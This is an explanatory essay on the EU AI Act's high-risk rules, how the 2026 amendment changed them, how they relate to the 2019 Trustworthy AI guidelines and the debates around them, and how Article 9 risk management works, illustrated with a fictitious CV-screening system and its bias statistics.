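# Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act: From Principles to Design Choices to Legal Conformity

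## The AI Act and the systems it calls high-risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules take effect in stages that end in August 2028. Its aims under Article 1 include improving the functioning of the internal market, promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and here called the 2026 amendment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy of the Act that shows the old and new wording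 together.

The Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. The legislature writes only essential requirements, in general terms, and European standards bodies fill in the technical detail. The manufacturer, or in some cases an outside body, checks the product against the requirements before it goes on sale with a CE marking. The AI Act extends this scheme to software and to the protection of fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A laboratory can measure whether a toy catches fire, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a system respects these rights.

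### Four tiers, and separate rules for models

The European Commission's page *AI Act* divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

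High-risk systems, the next tier, are lawful, but their makers will have to meet the Act's main requirements before selling them. Below this tier, the Act imposes transparency duties. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. These duties have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and can also apply to high-risk systems. The remaining systems, which the Commission says are the majority, face no specific requirements beyond a mild duty on companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI.

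The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. It defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. Large language models are the standard example. *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025 and do not replace the high-risk rules. A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model is still responsible for the tool. To help it meet that responsibility, Article 25(4) will require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the tool's maker needs. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose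 models.

### Providers and deployers

Most of the Act's duties fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act applies to any provider that sells into the EU, wherever it is based, and to foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

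The provider sets the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The system's risk class and most of its requirements depend on that description. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit how far providers can use wording to avoid the high-risk class. If a provider presents a product as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Terms of service that forbid hiring decisions would not exclude that use if the provider's advertisements show recruiters using the system.

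Under Article 25(1), a deployer, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could therefore become a provider. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over technical documentation, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

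National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover for prohibited practices (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026) and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk rules on employment tools (Glacis, *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, 2026).

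### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route, in Article 6(1), is based on existing product law. A system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body, because of risks to health or safety. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

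Whether a system is high-risk often depends on whether it counts as a "safety component", a term the 2026 amendment narrowed. A component now fulfils a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that solely assist users, optimise performance or add convenience do not qualify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) rightly calls this a narrower, safety-focused test, but a new Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its provider intended it for. Manufacturers of convenience features therefore still have to assess what would happen if those features failed.

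The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices and toys, but apply to products in Section B only through each sector's own legislation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now write requirements that match the Act's into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The second route, in Article 6(2), is separate from product law and applies to the uses listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only the particular uses listed within each area qualify, although the Commission can add new uses that pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed.

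Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, the reason is that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. In the Commission's draft examples, as summarized by the law firm Faegre Drinker in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a tool that scores and shortlists candidates is high-risk, and so is one that scores applicants' answers to decide whom to interview. A checker that flags potentially discriminatory words in a job advertisement is not high-risk.

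### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system can appear in Annex III and still escape. Article 6(3) exempts one that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption is open to a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed;
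- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares the ground for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The last of these seems to fit a recruiter's software, which arguably only prepares a human choice. But under the same article, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A program that scores applicants from their CVs fits this definition. The European Commission reaches the same result for a different reason in its example of a system that matches candidates with vacancies. That system cannot use the exception because its recommendations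 directly affect which candidates reach employers.

In the draft's part on Annex III, the European Commission holds that human involvement, such as a person at the end of the process, cannot change what a system is for and so does not by itself affect the system's classification. It can count only as evidence that the system's task really is procedural or preparatory. Where several modules together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would judge them as a single system, even if one of them would be exempt alone. It would treat AI agents that act together the same way.

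A provider that claims the exception has to document its reasoning before sale and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and Council kept it and only shortened the form.

All these readings are provisional. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it issued a draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, predicted a final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) still expects market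 surveillance authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark, so providers have good reason to take the draft seriously.

### What a high-risk system must meet

The essential requirements for the system itself occupy eight articles:

- Article 8: compliance with the seven articles that follow, in light of the intended purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: a risk management system that runs through the AI system's whole life.
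- Article 10: quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, and for how the provider handles them.
- Article 11: technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12: automatic logging of events while the system runs.
- Article 13: enough transparency, with instructions for use, for deployers to understand and use the output properly.
- Article 14: a design that allows people to oversee the system effectively.
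- Article 15: appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Other articles add duties for the organisations involved. For instance, a provider must have a quality management system, and a deployer must follow the instructions for use.

### The timetable after the 2026 postponement

As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements are not yet binding. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which industry had been seeking. The IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* counted more than 110 EU-based businesses among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The amendment delaying the requirements entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and guidance, and the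 slow creation of national authorities. They left the essential requirements largely unchanged, so providers mainly have more time to meet them.

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties for new systems | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ninth prohibition | none | 2 December 2026 |
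| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 preamble clarifies that this exemption covers a type and model of system, based on when the first unit was sold. A CV-screening product first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new private customers for years without meeting Articles 8 to 15, as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design has not changed.

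How much this protects in practice is hard to judge, because software changes often. The preamble to the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment. A system from before the deadline need not have had such an assessment. The text therefore leaves open whether replacing the language model underneath an old product would end its protection.

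### An invented example: the CV-screening system

In a fictitious case, a software company sells employers in the EU a system that reads CVs and draws up a shortlist for each vacancy. It built the system on another company's large language model. The software company is the provider, each employer that uses the system is a deployer, and the model's developer has the separate duties for general-purpose models. The system falls under point 4(a) of Annex III. Because it evaluates individual applicants from their personal data, the exception in Article 6(3) cannot apply.

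One employer uses the system for a recruitment round with 1,000 applicants, of whom 360 are qualified. The system shortlists 180.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Shortlisted | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Shortlisted and qualified | 96 | 48 | 144 |

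## What the EU means by trustworthy AI

Article 1 of the AI Act lists the uptake of "trustworthy" AI among the Act's aims, but the definitions in Article 3 do not explain the word. Its meaning comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier text without legal force. In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), an independent group of 52 people from industry, universities and civil society. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator at the time, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission asked for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on them, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

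### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

According to the European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the High-Level Expert Group on AI defined trustworthy AI as lawful (respecting all applicable laws), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social environment. The group considered each component necessary but not sufficient on its own. For example, a CV-screening system could break no law and still treat applicants in a way most people would find unfair. A system built with good intentions could still do harm by misreading CVs with an unusual layout.

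The Guidelines do not deal explicitly with the first component, lawful AI. The group gave guidance on the other two components and assumed that developers would obey existing law. This was sensible in 2019, because the EU had data protection and equality law but no law specifically on AI. But a developer can follow all of the Guidelines without learning whether a system is legal.

The group based the ethical component on four principles, which it derived from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter. Respect for human autonomy rules out systems that manipulate or subordinate people. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm. Fairness is both substantive (equal treatment of individuals and groups) and procedural (the ability to contest a decision and obtain a remedy). Explicability is the group's term for openness about what a system does and, as far as possible,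 why it produced a given result. The group did not rank the principles and accepted that they can conflict. For instance, a company checking whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority may have to collect ethnicity data that applicants would rather keep private.

Nobody can build software directly from principles this general, so the group turned them into seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and can step in when the system goes wrong.
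2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls the quality of all data and access to it.
4. Transparency: people can trace a result, receive an explanation suited to them, and know that they are dealing with AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involves those it affects.
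6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations, and is environmentally sustainable.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

### The self-assessment list

The Guidelines ended with a list of questions for checking a system against the seven requirements. The group revised the list after a trial in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the group also held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The final version, AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), appeared on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool.

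ALTAI is a voluntary questionnaire that an organisation answers about its own system. The group recommends a mixed team, which might include developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Before starting the questionnaire, the team should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers, among other things, whether the system could discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. The questions then cover the requirements one by one. Many begin with "Did you" and are about whether the organisation has a particular process.

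For the company behind the CV-screening system, many of these questions are design tasks. Under human agency, the team has to consider whether recruiters might rely too heavily on the shortlist and what procedure would prevent that. Under robustness, it has to consider data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, and decide what happens when a score has low confidence. A footnote warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests counting false positives and false negatives as well. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified person who reaches the shortlist, and a false negative is a qualified person who is left off it.

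The transparency questions cover whether the company can trace which data and which model led to a recommendation, which in practice requires logs and version control. The fairness questions cover which definition of fairness the company uses, whether it considered others, whether it consulted the affected communities about the choice, and how it measures the result. For example, the company would have to decide whether to compare shortlisting rates for all male and female applicants or only for qualified ones. Accountability requires the team to record conflicts between requirements and explain its trade-offs.

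ALTAI has no pass mark. A company can truthfully answer that it has defined fairness and measures it, whatever the measurements show, and no outsider checks the answers. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets even the seven requirements. It finished its work four years before the legislature adopted the AI Act, so a completed list does not prove legal conformity. The list is most useful early in development, when a team can still change the design easily.

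The questions on explanations fall short of the group's own standard. According to the introduction to that part, the people a decision affects, directly or indirectly, should be able to understand it as far as possible so that they can contest it. But both questions under "Explainability" concern users, who in hiring are the recruiters, and neither mentions the rejected applicant. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and will give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system's output.

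### From guidelines to law

The Commission took the first step towards legislation in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020. It found that some of the seven requirements already had counterparts in existing law, but that many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It therefore suggested binding requirements for high-risk applications and a voluntary label for the rest.

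The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act kept the distinction between binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary commitments elsewhere. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission traced the high-risk requirements to the Guidelines. It left environmental sustainability, accessibility, stakeholder participation and the diversity of development teams to voluntary codes of conduct.

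The European Parliament wanted the principles in the body of the law. Article 4a of the version it adopted on 14 June 2023 would have required everyone with duties under the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, which were the Guidelines' seven requirements without accountability. Under the same article, companies would have satisfied the principles for high-risk systems by meeting the Act's specific requirements, and for other systems the principles would have created no new obligations under the Act. The article's main effect would therefore have been to give courts and standards bodies an operative provision to interpret. The final Act left this article out. The present Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment inserted, is unrelated and covers the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

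The AI Act places the principles in its preamble, whose numbered paragraphs, called recitals, are not binding on their own, although courts use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to the "seven non-binding ethical principles" of 2019. This wording slightly demotes them, because the expert group had called the seven items requirements and used "principles" for the four more abstract ideas behind them. The recital encourages companies, researchers, civil society and standards bodies to take the seven principles into account in voluntary practices and standards.

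Recital 7 is more useful to someone arguing a case. The legislature stated there that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7* page shows. Where one of those rules is ambiguous, a lawyer can argue for the reading closer to the Guidelines. However, a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, does not change this. Its first recital repeats the aim of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" without defining it.

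Most of the seven requirements nevertheless have counterparts in the Act's articles, as a comparison with Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles that carry it | What the Act omits or leaves to other law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (design for oversight), 26(2) (people assigned to oversee), 27 (impact assessment by some deployers) | Emotional attachment and addictive design, except where a ban in Article 5 applies |
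| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Numerical thresholds |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (data governance), 4a (sensitive data for bias detection) | Privacy in general, which data protection law governs |
| Transparency | 11 (documentation), 12 (logs), 13 (information for deployers), 50 (disclosure of AI), 86 (explanation) | A right to an explanation for systems outside the high-risk class |
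| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10(2)(f) and (g) (bias in data), 16(l) (accessibility) | A definition of fairness; a duty to involve affected people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95(2) (voluntary codes) | Binding design requirements for high-risk systems |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management), 43 (conformity assessment), 72 and 73 (monitoring and incident reports), 85 (complaints), 99 (penalties) | An outside check of most Annex III systems; compensation for victims |

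### What became binding and what did not

The Act carried over robustness, data governance, documentation and human oversight most fully from the Guidelines. Each has its own article among the essential requirements, with more detail than the Guidelines contained. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, are referring to these duties when they argue that trustworthy AI is not a slogan in the EU, because the Act translates it into binding obligations. They are right about the essential requirements, although these do not apply yet. They add that a requirement that exists only in law remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks and checks that engineers can carry out and auditors can verify. They assign that job to technical standards.

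The Act weakens other parts of the Guidelines. ALTAI recommends a fundamental rights impact assessment to everyone who uses the list. Article 27 of the Act will require one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A private employer that uses the CV-screening system will not need one, although a hiring tool can affect the right to equal treatment. On fairness, Article 10 will require providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against those biases. It will not require them to choose a definition of fairness or to consult older or disabled applicants about it.

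The Act's duties towards workers are also narrower. One ALTAI question is whether an organisation informed and consulted workers and their representatives before introducing a system. Article 26(7) will require employers to inform them, but not to consult them, before using a high-risk system on workers in the workplace. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better.

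The 2026 amendment also weakened the duty of AI literacy, another provision in the spirit of the Guidelines. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among the staff who operate AI. Now they have to take measures to support the development of literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The softer rule matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) will still require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

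Societal and environmental well-being is the one requirement with no binding counterpart in the design of high-risk systems. The risk management system under Article 9 must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One could argue that this includes risks to the environment, because Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Charter rights that the Act protects. But nothing in Articles 8 to 15 requires a provider to measure or reduce the electricity its system uses. Providers will have to report any "serious incident", which the Act explicitly defines to include serious harm to the environment. Developers of general-purpose models must also document their models' known or estimated energy consumption, unless they qualify for the exemption for open-source models.

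For everything else, Article 95 relies on codes of conduct. The AI Office and the member states must facilitate codes with clear objectives and performance indicators. These codes can cover the ethical guidelines, energy-efficient design, inclusive development teams, stakeholder participation and the protection of vulnerable people. A company can write its own code, but no company has to sign one, and Article 99 sets no fine for ignoring one.

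### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Some critics reject the term "trustworthy AI" as well as the details of the Guidelines. During the consultation on the draft, the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force submitted a comment titled *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (2019). The philosophical version of this objection depends on distinguishing three ideas.

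Trust is an attitude of accepting vulnerability to someone and expecting them not to abuse it. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, but people often trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers. Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on a bridge is to act on the assumption that it will hold. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance by what a failure means to us. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on him.

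EU policy has mixed trust and trustworthiness from the start. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (2018) recommended an ethical approach partly because "it will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". A government can increase trust through good publicity, but trustworthiness requires better systems and better-behaved companies, and may even require telling people to trust a product less.

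Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argues that AI cannot be trustworthy at all. His argument, which takes the EU's Guidelines as a main target, runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust is more than reliance, because those we trust can betray us, while things we merely rely on can only fail.
2. Only a party that has motives towards us, such as goodwill, or that can bear responsibility for its actions, can betray us.
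3. AI systems have no such motives and cannot bear responsibility.
4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and to call it trustworthy is a mistake.

Some philosophers would dispute the first step of Ryan's argument. On "rational" accounts of trust, trusting another party means having good grounds to predict that they will do what we need, and making that prediction. Ryan grants that AI can meet this definition but replies that it describes reliance rather than trust. The third premise is hard to dispute for a tool that ranks CVs. The second is more open to challenge, because people also speak of being betrayed by a bank or a hospital, even though institutions have no feelings. Ryan's defenders can reply that institutions, unlike software, bear legal and moral responsibility and act through people who have motives.

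Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues reply differently in *Keep trusting!* (2024). They accept that machines lack motives but argue that trustworthiness in an artefact need not match trustworthiness in a person. It can consist of reliability together with morally important features such as fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy. This account is close to the Guidelines' own list, but it drops the link with betrayal, which Ryan considers the point of the concept.

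The expert group had already conceded in the glossary to the Guidelines that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and explained that it also meant trust in the people and processes behind a system throughout its life. This answers much of Ryan's objection. Accuracy is a property of software, but redress, consultation and accountability depend on organisations. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" means a reliable system run by people and institutions that deserve trust.

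The reply does not remove Ryan's practical worry that praising AI as trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. A label such as "trustworthy AI" on a sales brochure can do this. The Act mostly avoids the problem. Under Article 8, high-risk systems "shall comply" with the requirements, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for that compliance, and companies pay the fines. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object separately that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

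These accounts all suit recruiters better than applicants. A recruiter can decide how far to rely on the shortlist, but an applicant who needs the job has little choice about the software and has probably never heard of its provider. Whether applicants trust the software or its provider makes no difference to their position, so it helps them more if someone is accountable for the result.

### The charge of ethics washing

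The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the expert group and one of its sharpest critics. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in *Der Tagesspiegel* when the final Guidelines came out in April 2019, he called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and a marketing narrative invented by industry. He used the term "ethics washing" to describe companies cultivating ethical debate to gain time, distract the public and prevent or delay effective regulation.

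Metzinger was himself a member of the group. By his count, four of its 52 members were ethicists, and industry was heavily represented. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, the group's chair asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and other members then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published text lists "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger still called the Guidelines the best in the world on the subject, but argued that universities and civil society should take over the process from industry.

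One reply is that the AI HLEG never offered ethics as an alternative to law. Its draft stated that the Guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and did not aim to deter it. Such a statement is easy to make, so later events are better evidence. Voluntary ethics did not keep binding law away, even if industry hoped it would. In June 2019 the group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. Article 5 of the AI Act now prohibits social scoring by public and private bodies, and the Commission built the high-risk requirements on the Guidelines.

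The charge of delay is harder to dismiss. The high-risk requirements will begin to apply to employment tools in December 2027, more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines appeared. Part of that delay comes from the 2026 postponement, for which the expert group cannot fairly be blamed. Metzinger's other main example also remains outside the law, since Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The record suggests that the Guidelines prepared the ground for regulation, while the strictest limits depended on political decisions that an expert group could not make.

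### The demand for "legally trustworthy AI"

After the Commission published its proposal, Smuha worked with Emma Ahmed-Rengers, Adam Harkens and other colleagues on the component that the Guidelines had left aside. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021) starts from the view that people can have good grounds for trust only if the law itself protects them. Such a law must allocate responsibility for the harms and wrongs of AI, above all for violations of fundamental rights. It also needs effective enforcement, as the rule of law demands, and must secure transparency, accountability and public participation, without which regulation lacks democratic support.

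Smuha and her co-authors found that the 2021 proposal did not meet these standards. It treated fundamental rights too much as technical risks for providers to manage, and it let most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. It gave people affected by a system no right to complain to an authority and no say in whether or how it was used.

The legislature addressed some of this in the final text. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the people affected consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 will let them demand that the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. Deployers covered by Article 27 will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before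 they use it.

These additions are limited. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not entitle complainants to a decision on their own case. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Most providers of Annex III systems will still assess their own systems, and public participation is still left to voluntary codes.

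Defenders of the Act can reply that it was meant to supplement data protection and equality law, which already give individuals rights they can enforce in court. A woman whom the CV-screening system wrongly rejects can sue the employer for sex discrimination whether or not the provider has breached the AI Act. This is a fair answer about who is responsible for what, but it is weaker on enforcement, because she first has to suspect discrimination and then find facts to support her claim. The explanation under Article 86 may help her with her own case, but it will not show her how the system treated the other 999 applicants.

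## Risk management and the idea of acceptable risk

Article 9 will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system, which is a documented process for identifying risks, reducing them and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers of machinery and medical devices have long worked this way, though to protect health and safety rather than fundamental rights.

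Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, describes a process that continues throughout the system's life and has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
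2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that come to light in data from the system's use after sale.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks.

The rest of the article ranks the possible measures, requires tests against thresholds the provider has set in advance, and requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

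### Finding and estimating one risk

Suppose the first prototype of the CV-screening system ranks qualified people low if they have a career break. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into five stages. A parser extracts information from the CV, a model turns it into lists of numbers, the software scores the match with the vacancy, the scores produce a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. In the prototype, the parser copies employment dates into each applicant's profile, and the language model gives lower scores to profiles with gaps.

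The first design choice is what to look for. A test of overall accuracy could miss a penalty for career breaks, so the developers define a break as twelve months or more without paid work and label their test CVs accordingly. They record the penalty as a risk to fundamental rights. Many people take breaks to raise children or recover from illness, so penalising gaps can disadvantage women and disabled people. Article 10's rules on bias also address this problem.

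To estimate the probability, the developers run two sets of CVs through simulated vacancies: 2,000 from qualified people with a break and 2,000 from equally qualified people without one. The prototype shortlists 22% of the first group and 44% of the second, so a break halves a qualified person's chances of being shortlisted. Severity is harder to quantify. Missing one interview is a modest harm, but rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, and if many employers buy the same system, the same people lose out at all of them. The company therefore rates the severity as high.

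The developers also have to consider misuse. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This includes misuse in good faith, such as a recruiter typing "no gaps in employment" into the field for job requirements. The company foresees this and forbids it in the instructions for use, but does not change the software.

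Step 4 of Article 9's risk management process refers only to the risks from step 1, which concern the system's intended purpose. However, Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated under all the steps, including the risk of misuse.

### Choosing measures in the legal order

Article 9(5) sets an order for risk management measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. Without this order, many providers would start with a warning, which costs little and leaves the recruiter to manage the risk.

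The company cannot retrain the language model it bought, but it controls the parser. The new parser converts employment dates into months of relevant experience and then removes the dates. The developers considered instructing the model to ignore employment gaps, but chose to withhold the dates because they could not be sure the model would follow the instruction.

Some traces of a career break remain, such as the phrase "returned to work after parental leave". As a control, the system scores each CV a second time without such phrases and refers the CV to a recruiter if its rank changes markedly. The company warns in the instructions that the system may still undervalue people with career breaks. Under Article 9(5), providers must consider the knowledge and training they can expect of a deployer, so the company writes this warning for small firms that have no personnel department.

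Measures can also conflict with each other, and Article 9(4) requires providers to take this into account. Without dates, the system cannot detect that a nurse's training is out of date, which makes it less accurate for that vacancy. The company therefore makes an exception and has the parser keep the dates if the job requirements depend on them.

### Testing and the final judgement

Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. The provider must define these before testing so that it cannot choose a threshold that its results happen to meet. The company decides that the gap between the two groups' shortlisting rates must be below five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

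The revised system shortlists 41% of qualified people with a break and 43% of those without one. The gap in this sample is two points, but a sample can understate the true gap. With 2,000 CVs in each group, the standard error is about 1.56 points, and the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 2 + 1.645 × 1.56, or about 4.6 points, so the system passes. With only 400 CVs in each group, the same rates would give an upper limit of 7.7 points, and the system would fail. A probabilistic threshold therefore also determines how much test data the company needs.

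The company must then judge whether the residual risk, which remains after all these measures, is acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because several hazards can affect the same person. A refugee, for example, may have a career break, a foreign degree and an unusual CV layout. The company finds the residual risk acceptable at both levels and starts selling the system.

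Step 3 continues after the sale. In the recruitment round with 1,000 applicants, 60 of the 360 qualified applicants had a career break. The company knows this only because experienced recruiters later read every CV, including those the system had rejected.

| Shortlisted among qualified people | With a career break | Without a break | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, test data | 440 of 2,000 (22%) | 880 of 2,000 (44%) | 22 points |
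| Revised system, test data | 820 of 2,000 (41%) | 860 of 2,000 (43%) | 2 points |
| Revised system, employer's round | 12 of 60 (20%) | 132 of 300 (44%) | 24 points |

The gap in the employer's round is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the system had shortlisted qualified applicants with breaks at the same rate as the others, it would have chosen about 26 of them instead of 12. Comparing men and women would not have revealed the problem, because the system shortlisted 40% of the qualified applicants of each sex.

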